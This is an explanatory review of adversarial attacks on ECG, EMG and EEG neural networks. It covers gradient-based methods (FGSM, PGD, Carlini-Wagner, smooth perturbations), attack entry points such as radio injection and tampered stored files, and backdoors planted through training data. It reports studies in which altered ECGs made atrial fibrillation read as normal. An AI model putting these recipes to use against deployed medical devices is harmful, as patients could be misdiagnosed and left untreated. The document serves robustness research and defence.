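# Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for ECG, EMG and EEG signals, and the defences against them

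## What are ECG, EMG and EEG models, and what is an adversarial example?

Electrocardiograms (ECGs), electromyograms (EMGs) and electroencephalograms (EEGs) record the small voltages that the heart, the skeletal muscles and the brain produce. Electrodes pick up these voltages, usually from the skin, and neural networks turn many of the recordings into decisions, such as whether a heart rhythm is normal, whether a seizure has begun or which way a wheelchair should turn. An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made small changes so that a network gets it wrong, although a human expert would still read it the same way. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) altered single-lead ECGs in this way, and their network changed its diagnosis for 74% of the recordings it had classified correctly.

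Adversarial examples first drew attention in image classifiers in 2013. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, extended the idea to brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), systems that turn brain signals into commands for a device. They warned that attacks could make wheelchairs and exoskeletons malfunction, or cause patients with disorders of consciousness to be misdiagnosed.

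### The signals and the tasks

In an ECG, each heartbeat appears as a low bump (the P wave) when the upper chambers of the heart activate, then a tall spike (the QRS complex) when the lower chambers do. A hospital ECG records 12 leads, or views of the heart, from electrodes on the limbs and chest, while a watch or hand-held device records one. Networks are usually trained to detect arrhythmias, especially atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers activate without coordination. *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* (Clifford, Liu and colleagues, 2017) puts its prevalence at 1–2% of the general population. Older detectors look for one of its two signs, either absent P waves or irregular gaps between the spikes. A deep network instead learns its features from labelled recordings.

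Surface EMG measures the activity of the muscle fibres under a pair of electrodes. Several pairs around the forearm record a pattern that differs between hand movements, and a network that recognises these movements can control a prosthetic hand or a computer. EEG is by far the weakest of the signals because it has to cross the skull. Neurologists use it to find seizures, and brain-computer interface (BCI) engineers use it to decode commands.

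The amplitudes and frequency bands below come from *Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices* (Covi, Donati and colleagues, 2021). The sampling rates and channel counts are typical of current datasets and devices.

| | ECG | EMG | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | 50–3,000 µV | 10–10,000 µV | 1–100 µV |
| Frequency band | 0.5–200 Hz | 20–1,000 Hz | 0.1–100 Hz |
| Sampling rate | 300–500 Hz | 1,000 Hz or more | 250–1,024 Hz, often reduced to 128 Hz |
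| Channels | 1 or 12 | a few to 64 | 4 to 256 |
| Common task | arrhythmia detection | gesture recognition | seizure detection, BCI commands |

These ranges are rough. Palumbo, Vizza and colleagues (2021), in *Biopotential Signal Monitoring Systems in Rehabilitation*, put EMG at 50 µV to 20 mV, with frequencies up to 2,000 Hz. The sampling rate depends on the highest frequency to be captured, because a recorder must take more than two samples per cycle at that frequency. *Wearable technology in stroke rehabilitation* puts the highest EMG frequencies at around 400–500 Hz and therefore gives a sampling rate of 1,000 Hz, while the guidelines in *Analysis and Biophysics of Surface EMG for Physiotherapists and Kinesiologists* recommend at least 5,000 Hz.

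A BCI needs a brain response that the user can produce at will or that a stimulus reliably triggers. In motor imagery, the user imagines moving a hand, a foot or the tongue. Rhythms at 8–12 Hz and 18–26 Hz then weaken over the area of cortex that controls that body part. For a hand, this area is on the opposite side of the head. These changes are faint and vary a good deal between people and from day to day.

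The P300 is a positive deflection in the EEG about 300 milliseconds after a rare stimulus that the user was waiting for. A P300 speller flashes the letters of a 6×6 grid in random order, and the flashes that evoke a P300 contain the letter the user wants. Steady-state visual evoked potentials (SSVEPs) are responses of the visual cortex at the frequency of a flickering target. Each target on the screen flickers at its own frequency, so the network only has to identify the frequency of the response to tell which target the user is looking at.

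### The networks

Most models in this field are one-dimensional convolutional networks. Such a network slides a short filter along the recording. At each position it multiplies the samples under the filter by learned weights and adds up the products, so a spike-shaped filter gives a large output wherever the signal has a spike. The outputs form a new series, the next layer applies its own filters to that series, and the last layer converts the result into one score per class. Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer network designed for the competition that Clifford and colleagues organised. It reached an accuracy of 88% on unaltered ECGs.

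EEG adds a second dimension, the position of the electrode on the scalp. *EEGNet* (Lawhern, Solon and colleagues, 2016) builds this dimension into a compact network that is now a standard target in attack studies. The network's first layer has filters half a second long, which come to act as band-pass filters. For each filter, a depthwise convolution learns a set of weights over the electrodes to pick out a rhythm at a particular place on the head. A separable convolution then summarises each resulting series over half a second and mixes the summaries, and the last layer assigns the classes.

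EEGNet is a very small network. The versions that Lawhern and colleagues tested have between 796 and 2,322 parameters, depending on the task, while DeepConvNet, a general-purpose EEG network, has roughly 152,000 to 176,000. When they trained and tested on the same person's data, EEGNet still matched or beat DeepConvNet on all four tasks. DeepConvNet and its smaller relative ShallowConvNet appear in many attack papers as DeepCNN and ShallowCNN. More recent work also uses foundation models, which are large encoders trained on many recordings and then adapted to particular tasks.

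### The datasets

A handful of public datasets recur throughout the literature.

- **PhysioNet 2017**: 8,528 single-lead ECGs of 9 to 61 seconds at 300 Hz, from a hand-held device, in four classes (normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm, too noisy to classify).
- **MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database**: 48 half-hour ECGs with two channels at 360 Hz and a label on every beat.
- **PTB-XL**: 21,799 hospital ECGs of ten seconds, with 12 leads at 500 Hz, from 18,869 patients.
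- **BNCI2014001**, also known as BCI Competition IV dataset 2a: motor-imagery EEG from nine people, with 22 electrodes at 250 Hz and four classes (left hand, right hand, feet, tongue).
- **CHB-MIT**: long scalp EEG recordings at 256 Hz, mostly from children with epilepsy that drugs did not control, with the start and end of each seizure marked.

Two papers that name the same dataset may have used slightly different versions of it. Clifford and colleagues list 46 of the same 8,528 PhysioNet 2017 recordings as too noisy, while Han and colleagues list 279. A single expert assigned all the original labels, and the organisers warned that they would revise some, which probably explains the difference. Older papers on PTB-XL count 21,837 recordings, including 38 duplicates that Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2022) later removed in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*.

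### From the electrode to the network

To make a PhysioNet 2017 recording, a person holds one electrode in each hand. Ions carry the current inside the body, and a chemical reaction at each electrode's metal surface transfers it to electrons in the circuit. An amplifier magnifies the voltage difference between the hands, which cancels most of the mains hum because the hum reaches both hands almost equally.

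The device then sends the trace to a phone as sound, on a 19 kHz carrier whose frequency shifts by 200 Hz per millivolt. The phone's microphone picks up the tone, and software recovers the ECG from it. The stored file has 300 samples per second, a frequency band of 0.5–40 Hz and a range of ±5 mV, according to *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms*. An application on the phone uploads the file automatically (PhysioNet, 2017). Before the recording reaches a neural network, software normally rescales it, most often by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation (z-scoring).

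EMG and EEG systems differ in detail but have much the same sequence of parts: electrode, amplifier and filters, analogue-to-digital converter, wireless link, computer. Many add a notch filter to remove 50 or 60 Hz interference from the power line. Some newer electrodes work through clothing or a car seat. *A Systematic Review of Design of Electrodes and Interfaces* (Klaić, Cindrić and colleagues, 2026) reports that these are especially sensitive to electrical noise and to people moving nearby.

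An attacker could step in at several points along this path:

1. **At the electrodes.** *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (2025) describes perturbations that reach EMG sensors by radio. Such a perturbation has to survive the amplifier and the filters. In the hand-held ECG above, anything outside 0.5–40 Hz would largely vanish before storage.
2. **Between the filters and the network.** Zhang and Wu assume a "jamming module" here, which adds the perturbation to the cleaned signal. They argue that this is feasible because many BCIs transmit preprocessed EEG to a computer, a phone or the cloud, so that an attacker could tamper with the transmitter or the receiver.
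3. **In the stored file**, on the phone or on a server, where the attacker can change each sample exactly as calculated.
4. **In the training data**, before anyone uses the model. Contaminated recordings can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule by which some trigger in the signal forces an output of the attacker's choice.

The significance of a result depends heavily on where the attacker adds the perturbation. Han and colleagues and Zhang and Wu all computed their perturbations on existing recordings, so the perturbations did not have to pass through the filters or keep pace with a live signal.

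### The definition, and how to measure "small"

Let x be a recording with C channels and T samples per channel, y its correct class and f(x) the class that the model assigns. An adversarial perturbation δ is an array of the same shape, computed so that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The sum x + δ is the adversarial example. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the whole array as one number. The definition assumes that y is still the right answer for x + δ. If someone alters an ECG until it really shows atrial fibrillation, the result is no longer an attack on the classifier. The budget is an imperfect substitute for judging whether y still applies. For example, Han and colleagues found that standard methods left square-wave steps in the trace that no heart produces.

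δ differs from random noise because it is computed. When Zhang and Wu added random noise of the same amplitude to their EEG recordings, accuracy hardly changed. The common algorithms, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and its many-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), use the model's gradients to choose which direction to move each sample.

Most papers measure the size of the perturbation δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single sample, max |δ(c,t)|. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σ δ(c,t)²). For example, a 30-second single-lead ECG at 300 Hz has 9,000 samples. If the attacker shifts every sample by 10 µV, the ℓ∞ norm is 10 µV and the ℓ2 norm is 10 × √9,000, or about 949 µV. With the same ℓ2 budget, the attacker could instead change one sample by about 949 µV, creating a spike comparable in size to a heartbeat,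 which an ℓ∞ budget of 10 µV would rule out. An ℓ2 budget is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the recording and the number of channels.

The unit needs the same care. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, give 10 µV as an example of a standard limit for an imperceptible change to an ECG. On an EEG of 1–100 µV, the same change could be as large as the signal. Many papers state ε in standard deviations instead, because they apply the attack after z-scoring. To convert, multiply by the standard deviation σ of the signal before normalisation:

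ε in microvolts = ε in standard deviations × σ in microvolts.

Zhang and Wu z-scored one of their EEG datasets and set ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, which is 2 µV for a signal with σ = 20 µV. For an ECG with σ = 200 µV, the same ε would be 20 µV, twice the limit that Jia and Liao mention. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations at every sample has a hundredth of the signal's power. That gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, close to the 20.26 dB that Zhang and Wu report.

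For their P300 data, they subtracted the mean and divided by 10, again with ε = 0.1. That budget is one unit of the original recording, whatever its standard deviation. The paper doesn't give the unit, but if the file was in microvolts, the budget is 1 µV. The signal-to-noise ratio of 20.43 decibels implies a standard deviation of roughly 10 units, so the budget is again about a tenth of a standard deviation.

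### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, which can happen when the model leaks or its developers publish it. Developers also run white-box attacks on their own systems to find the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters. Zhang and Wu imagine an attacker who buys a commercial BCI, feeds it their own EEG and records its outputs. The attacker trains a substitute model on these inputs and outputs, computes perturbations on the substitute and tries them on the original. This method depends on transfer, which means that a perturbation computed on one model also works against another. Zhang and Wu use the term gray-box for attacks in which the attacker has the original training data but not the model.

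Recent work assumes that the attacker has less and less access to the target model. Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, attack systems that identify people by their EEG, using algorithms that alter stolen recordings without any knowledge of the target system. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) concerns the transfer of attacks from public EEG encoders to the private models that others build on them, without any queries to the private model.

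An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong output chosen by the attacker. Han and colleagues used untargeted attacks on normal, noisy and other recordings, but targeted attacks on atrial fibrillation recordings to get them labelled "normal", an error that could leave a patient untreated and at risk of a stroke. These attacks all take place at test time and change only the input. A backdoor attack takes place during training and changes the model itself, which may still perform well on every recording without the trigger.

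Papers report either the attack success rate or the model's robust accuracy, and the two are easy to confuse. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified recordings that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of all recordings that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered signals. If a model has a clean accuracy of 90% and an attack has a success rate of 80%, the model still correctly classifies 20% of that 90%, so its robust accuracy is 18%.

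## How is an unnoticeable perturbation computed, and why does so small a change work?

To train a neural network, software computes a loss L(x, y), which is high when the network gives recording x a low score for its correct class y. The software works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed, works out how the loss would change if each sample of the recording changed slightly, and adjusts the samples to raise the loss. These sensitivities, one number per sample, make up the gradient ∇L(x, y). An attacker with white-box access can compute it in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

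### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function replaces each sensitivity with +1 or −1. The attack then adds ε to each sample where a higher voltage would raise the loss, and subtracts ε where a lower voltage would. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation is therefore exactly ε.

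The formula follows from treating the loss as linear in the samples near x. If gᵢ is the gradient at sample i, a perturbation δ changes the loss by Σ gᵢδᵢ. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the maximum permitted size, ε, which increases the loss by ε Σ|gᵢ| in total. Samples with a tiny gradient move as far as the rest, because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

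A single gradient step can be enough to reverse a model's output. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for auditing EEG seizure detectors, shows an FGSM step with ε = 0.05 (ℓ∞, on the normalised input) against EEGNet. The network's seizure probability rose from 0.05 to 0.89 for a stretch of background EEG and fell from 0.90 to 0.12 for a stretch recorded during a seizure. The altered traces almost exactly overlapped the originals.

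### Many steps: PGD

The straight-line approximation gets worse further from x, so the direction that FGSM picks at the start may be a poor one by the end of the step. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

Clip is the projection, which moves any sample more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted value. Han and colleagues ran 20 steps with α = 1 and ε = 10 in the ℓ∞ norm, so a sample whose gradient kept the same sign reached its limit after ten steps. They give no unit, but it is probably microvolts, since Jia and Liao also mention a limit of 10 µV.

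PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss further, even though a more damaging perturbation exists elsewhere within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely different perturbations but similar final losses, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Researchers often measure robust accuracy with PGD for this reason, though the experiment can't rule out a rare, much more damaging perturbation that all the runs missed.

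### The smallest change that works: Carlini-Wagner

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damage within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the outcome, a chosen wrong class t, and look for the smallest change that produces it. In its ℓ2 version, their attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

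Zᵢ is the logit of class i, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The function g is the gap between the highest logit among the other classes and the logit of the target class. For example, if an ECG gets a logit of 5 for atrial fibrillation and 2 for "normal", and the attacker wants "normal", then g is 3. It falls to 0 when the two logits are equal. If κ = 0, g stops there, but with a larger κ it keeps falling until "normal" leads by κ. A larger κ therefore makes the network more confident in its error but requires a larger perturbation.

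The constant c sets the weight given to reducing g relative to keeping the perturbation small. If c is too small, the attack fails because the optimiser barely changes the recording, and if c is too large, the attack succeeds but the perturbation is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, whereas FGSM takes a single step.

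After comparing seven versions of g, they chose logits over probabilities because logits change far more evenly between the original image and the adversarial example. When a network is confident, its output probabilities hardly change with small changes in the input. For one loss based on these probabilities, the average gradient was roughly half a million times larger at the nearest adversarial example (about 2⁻¹) than at the original image (about 2⁻²⁰), so no single value of c suits both points.

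For images, the attack must also keep each pixel between black and white. ECG voltages have no such fixed limits, so Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) dropped this constraint when they adapted the attack to ECGs in *ECGadv*.

### Square waves, and two ways to avoid them

Plain PGD works on an ECG network, but it leaves visible marks on the trace. Neighbouring samples pass through the same filters, so their gradients often share a sign for several samples in a row. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, not its size, so all the samples in such a run move together. After enough steps, the whole run sits at +ε or −ε. Where the sign flips, the perturbation can jump by 2ε between adjacent samples. With a budget of 10 µV, that is 20 µV in a three-hundredth of a second. These jumps turn the perturbation into a series of plateaus with vertical edges, which stand out on the smooth stretches between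 heartbeats. Han and colleagues expected a physician to recognise such a trace as false.

An ℓ2 penalty does not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues used one in their Carlini-Wagner attack, it left runs of small peaks that rarely occur in a heart rhythm. They attribute these peaks to the use of an ℓp norm, which adds up changes sample by sample, whereas people judge a curve by its overall shape.

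Han and colleagues make the perturbation smooth by construction. Their method, smooth adversarial perturbations (SAP), starts from an array θ with one number per sample and blurs it before adding it to the ECG:

x_adv(θ) = x + (1/5) · Σⱼ θ ∗ Kⱼ

The star stands for convolution, the sliding weighted sum that the networks themselves use. Here the weights are fixed, and the five kernels K₁ to K₅ contain them. Each is a bell-shaped Gaussian curve, with widths of 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples and standard deviations of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 samples. At 300 Hz, the widest kernel averages over about 63 milliseconds. The attack has three stages:

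1. Run ordinary PGD on the ECG for 20 steps and use the resulting perturbation as the first θ.
2. Run 40 more steps on θ. At each step, blur θ, add the result to the ECG, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, and clip θ to ±ε.
3. Blur the final θ and add it to the ECG.

SAP applies the blur inside the optimisation because blurring a finished PGD perturbation might remove much of the detail that fooled the network. The gradient passes through the blur, so the optimiser finds a θ that still fools the network after blurring. The weights of each kernel add up to 1, so the blurred perturbation also stays within the budget. With these five kernels, the largest possible jump between neighbouring samples falls from 2ε to about 0.33ε, or from 20 µV to about 3.3 µV for a budget of 10 µV.

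Chen and colleagues instead penalise roughness. They keep the Carlini-Wagner objective but replace the squared ℓ2 norm with

d_smooth(δ) = var(δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁),

the variance of the differences between neighbouring samples. A square wave has differences of zero almost everywhere and a few very large ones, so its variance is high. At 300 Hz, a 1 Hz square wave scores about 120 times as high as a 1 Hz sine wave of the same height. According to Chen and colleagues, a score of zero means that the whole trace has shifted by a constant. Strictly, a straight ramp also scores zero, since its differences are all equal. The metric alone therefore does not limit the size of a slow drift, although Chen and colleagues do keep the mean and variance of the altered ECG fixed. They also tested a version that adds 0.01 times the squared ℓ2 norm.

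They had first considered dynamic time warping, an established measure of similarity between curves that allows one curve to stretch in time to match the other. A differentiable version took 12.28 seconds of processor time per optimisation step, compared with 0.05 seconds for the smoothness metric. In their tests, most human viewers judged the signals with smoother perturbations closer to the original.

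Researchers disagree about whether smoother perturbations are always less visible. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) restricts the perturbation to short sections of the series and removes some of the perturbation's low-frequency content, on the grounds that slow changes are easier to notice. The paper covers time series in general, but on an ECG, where the baseline often drifts as the patient breathes, a slow change may well be less noticeable than a sharp one.

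### One perturbation for many recordings

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each recording. A universal perturbation is a single array v that the attacker adds to any recording. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it by two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε, and f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for at least a share r of all recordings x.

The share r is the fooling rate. It counts every changed output, including those where the model was already wrong, so it is not quite the same as the attack success rate.

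Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of example inputs x. If x + v already fools the model, the algorithm moves on to the next input. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra change that would alter the model's output for x + v, adds that change to v and projects v back into the budget. It repeats the pass until the fooling rate is high enough. On image networks, shuffling the examples produced different universal perturbations that had little in common numerically.

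ECGs appear to be harder to attack in this way. Jia and Liao report that a universal perturbation limited to 10 µV is ineffective because the shape of the heartbeat varies too much from person to person. Timing probably adds to the difficulty, since a fixed perturbation lines up differently with the heartbeats in each recording.

### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how changes of a few microvolts can reverse a decision. It multiplies each sample xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

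s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

The output is "atrial fibrillation" if s is positive and "normal" otherwise. Suppose the input is again the 30-second ECG with n = 9,000 samples, and all the weights have the same size a, some positive and some negative.

An attacker who wants to raise the score adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every term of the sum then grows by εa, and the score rises by

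ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁ = 9,000 εa.

The sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, is called the ℓ1 norm. If each sign is instead chosen at random, the changes have the same size, but about half raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical shift is then the standard deviation of the sum, √9,000 · εa, or about 95εa. The computed perturbation therefore shifts the score about 95 times as far as random noise of the same amplitude.

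With ε = 10 µV and a = 0.001 per microvolt, the attacker shifts the score by 90, while random signs shift it by about 0.95. If a recording has a score of −20, the random noise won't change its classification, but the attacker can change it to "atrial fibrillation" with just over 2 µV per sample.

The factor √n is about 245 for a ten-second, 12-lead ECG at 500 Hz, which has 60,000 samples. Unequal weights reduce the factor, because samples with small weights contribute little. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the factor for 9,000 samples is about 76 instead of 95. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the general result that linear classifiers tolerate random noise better than adversarial perturbations by a factor that grows as √n.

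This explains why Zhang and Wu found that random noise of the same amplitude as their attack hardly affected accuracy on EEG signals. An expert doesn't see the attack because each sample changes only slightly, and the changes have an effect only when a model adds up thousands of samples with the right weights.

### Natural noise compared with worst-case noise

Real recordings contain a lot of noise, and it has more structure than coin tosses. Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, measured its effect with ECGs from 2,678 people, labelled as normal, atrial fibrillation or ST depression (a lowered segment after the QRS complex). They filtered the recordings, then added a mix of recorded noise from baseline wander, electrode movement and motion, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5–10 dB. Their network's input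 was each ECG converted to an image, either a scalogram, which plots frequency content over time, or an "attractor", which plots the shape of the waveform.

They scored the network by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When trained and tested on clean ECGs, the network scored 0.79 with scalograms and 0.70 with attractors. On noisy ECGs, these scores fell by about 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. Baseline wander alone lowered F1 by less than 0.04. Training the network on noisy recordings instead lowered its score on clean ones by less than 0.05.

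At 5–10 dB, the noise has between a tenth and a third of the signal's power. Zhang and Wu's computed EEG perturbations, at about 20 dB, had about a hundredth of the signal's power. They caused many more errors than the natural noise, which did moderate damage with 10 to 30 times their relative power. The two experiments used different signals and networks, so this comparison is only rough.

*A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) tests the same ECG networks against white noise, 100-step PGD and SAP. On MIT-BIH, the networks with ordinary training handled white noise up to an amplitude of 0.1 better than all the networks trained to resist attacks. Resistance to random noise is therefore a poor guide to resistance to an attacker.

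The results on CPSC2018, a set of hospital ECGs from a Chinese competition, don't fit this pattern. The ordinary convolutional network did much worse under white noise than the best alternative, and some adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy to white noise than to PGD. If the noise and the PGD perturbations had the same amplitude, PGD must have missed the worst perturbations for those networks, because an attacker could also use random noise within the amplitude limit.

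### Are adversarial examples rare points?

Han and colleagues tested whether adversarial ECGs occupy tiny, isolated regions where ordinary data almost never fall, as an early explanation of adversarial examples suggested. They took one adversarial ECG, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 (half the budget), smoothed the resulting perturbation with the SAP kernels and clipped it to the budget. They did this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified every variant.

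They then joined the left part of one variant to the right part of another at a point where the two curves crossed. All these hybrids also fooled the network. For a single ECG, they drew 1,000 new signals at random from the band between the highest and lowest variant at each moment and smoothed them as before, and all 1,000 fooled the network. Across the test set, adding noise still gave adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked.

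This rules out the possibility that the adversarial examples are isolated points for most of the recordings. It does not show that adversarial examples are common around an ordinary ECG, because every variant started from a perturbation that already worked. Averaging by the kernels also reduced the noise's standard deviation from 5 to about 1.5, compared with a perturbation budget of 10. In the linear example, random noise hardly moves the score, so a recording already well past the decision boundary should stay there. The experiment fits that prediction, and the remaining 12.4% may be recordings that the attack had barely pushed across the boundary.

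### How far does the linear explanation go?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason as the linear classifier, because their main building blocks are kept close to linear to make training easier. If this is right, the direction of a perturbation matters, not its exact end point. The same perturbations should then work on two networks that learn similar weights from similar data, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks.

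FGSM's success supports this view, because its formula assumes a linear loss. Carlini and Wagner found more evidence when they moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reaches the opposite conclusion, that its evidence "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the linear explanation. Many networks consist of a large number of exactly linear pieces joined at their edges. If the explanation held literally, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. The paper finds that they lie on different pieces, and that the FGSM direction crosses more edges than a random direction does.

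The two findings are compatible, because a path can cross many pieces whose slopes differ only slightly, so that the logit still rises almost in a straight line. A linear approximation may be good enough to find an attack even where it is not exact. But the linear account is clearly incomplete, because Mądry and colleagues found some successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image, which cannot happen in a linear model. All these measurements come from image networks, and the linear account does not identify which features of an ECG or EEG a network weights too heavily.

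### Does the weakness lie at particular frequencies?

In body signals, it is natural to look for those features by frequency. In experiments with arrhythmia networks on MIT-BIH and seizure networks on CHB-MIT, perturbations at 0–5 Hz reduced performance most steeply. Two other methods, a learned weighting of the frequencies and an analysis of the gradients, showed a similar pattern across frequencies. The seizure networks remained highly sensitive to changes in the delta band, the slowest EEG rhythms, even under strict limits on which frequencies the attack could use.

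An attacker who can use only a few frequencies will generally need a larger perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that restricting the attacker to m randomly chosen directions out of n increases the smallest perturbation that fools a linear classifier by a factor of about √(n/m). A recording sampled at 300 Hz can represent frequencies up to 150 Hz, and the 0–5 Hz band is a thirtieth of that range. If the network were no more sensitive to this band than to randomly chosen directions, the attacker would need a perturbation about 5.5 times as large in the ℓ2 norm. If a much smaller one works, the network's decisions must depend unusually strongly on that band.

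Slow waves don't seem to be the whole explanation. The ECG networks became significantly more robust when the 5–20 Hz band, which contains much of the QRS complex, was protected from the attack, so the attacks must have exploited those frequencies too. In EEG, a network may give weight to low frequencies simply because they contain most of the signal's power.

The frequency profile also varies between networks. *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) adds activity to EEG recordings in one frequency band at a time. Two of the models, CSBrain and CBraMod, degraded most when weak activity was added in the theta and alpha bands, roughly 4–13 Hz, and recovered when it was added in the faster beta band. The test shows which bands affect a model, but because the additions were not adversarial, it does not show where an attack would work best. It still makes it less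 likely that all networks are weakest at 0–5 Hz.

The same work tests whether the models respond to the shape of a wave or only to its power. Every model gave a higher seizure probability after at least one addition of seizure-like activity. Several also responded strongly to pink noise of the same power, which contains no seizure-like waveform. A network that reacts to the power in a band will react to anything that changes that power, which may be part of why small perturbations work. This doesn't explain why training produces such a network when the experts who label the data look at the shapes.

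Han and colleagues suggest that experts are harder to fool because they rely on coarse features, such as the interval between heartbeats and the form of the P wave, which a small perturbation barely alters. This explains why the physician and the network disagree. The timing of a heartbeat is a coarse feature, but a reader measures it from sharp spikes, and a slow wave of a few microvolts leaves it unchanged. The explanation is therefore hard to reconcile with the results on slow waves only if "coarse" means "low-frequency".

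*Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* lists two further explanations from the wider literature. One is that training data are too sparse. Even a large collection of ECGs covers very little of a space with thousands of dimensions, so the network's behaviour between recordings is largely unconstrained. But networks also fail on slightly altered copies of their training recordings, so the gaps must begin very close to the data. The other explanation is a large local Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest rate at which the loss can change as the input moves a short distance. When the constant is large, a small perturbation can increase the loss greatly. Developers can measure the constant and reduce it, but it is nearly circular as an explanation, because it describes how steep the loss is around a recording without explaining why training made it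 so.

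## How easily are ECG classifiers fooled?

An attacker who knows the network and can edit the stored recording can get most ECGs misclassified, and nearly all of them with a large enough perturbation. Some attacks need only the network's final classification. Researchers disagree about whether a cardiologist would notice the change and how much that matters.

### Single-lead ECGs with a limit of 10 µV

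Han and colleagues trained their 13-layer network on 90% of the PhysioNet 2017 recordings and attacked it on the remaining 10%. Its F1 score on unaltered ECGs was 0.87. Smooth perturbations with ε = 10 (ℓ∞, probably in microvolts) changed its diagnosis for 74% of the ECGs it had classified correctly. Its accuracy therefore fell from 88% to about 23%. On standard ECG paper, where 1 mV takes up 10 mm, a change of 10 µV moves the line by a tenth of a millimetre.

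Two clinicians, one a specialist in cardiac electrophysiology, then looked at 250 pairs of ECGs, each an original and its altered version. On average, they put both ECGs in the same class for 246.5 pairs (98.6%). The preprint also reports that the network misdiagnosed 98.6% of the altered signals. The second figure presumably covers only ECGs on which the attack had already worked, so it is not the attack success rate.

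The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. Medical Xpress' news report on the published version, *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), repeats the 74% and the clinicians' 1.4% disagreement, and adds that the researchers thought the attack would be difficult to reproduce outside the laboratory.

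In a separate test, the clinicians saw an original ECG beside an altered version and had to identify the altered one. They were correct on 95% of 100 pairs made with plain PGD, but on only 62% of 100 pairs made with smooth perturbations. The electrophysiologist scored 65% on the smooth pairs and the other clinician 59%.

A reader who guesses will score 50% on average and will reach 65 or more out of 100 less than once in 500 attempts, so the electrophysiologist could see some difference. The other clinician could have scored 59% by guessing. Han and colleagues' word "indistinguishable" is slightly too strong for these results, although smoothing clearly made the perturbation much harder to spot.

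The 95% for plain PGD is surprising if the perturbation budget was in microvolts, because the largest jumps would then be only 0.2 mm high on standard ECG paper. Either the clinicians saw enlarged traces or the budget was in another unit.

### Choosing the wrong diagnosis

Chen and colleagues attacked a different network trained on the same data, an open-source residual network with 34 layers. They used only targeted attacks. They took 360 normal ECGs, 360 with atrial fibrillation, 360 with other rhythms and 220 noisy ones, and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the other three classes in turn. This gave 12 pairs of original and target class, and 3,900 attacks for each version of the method.

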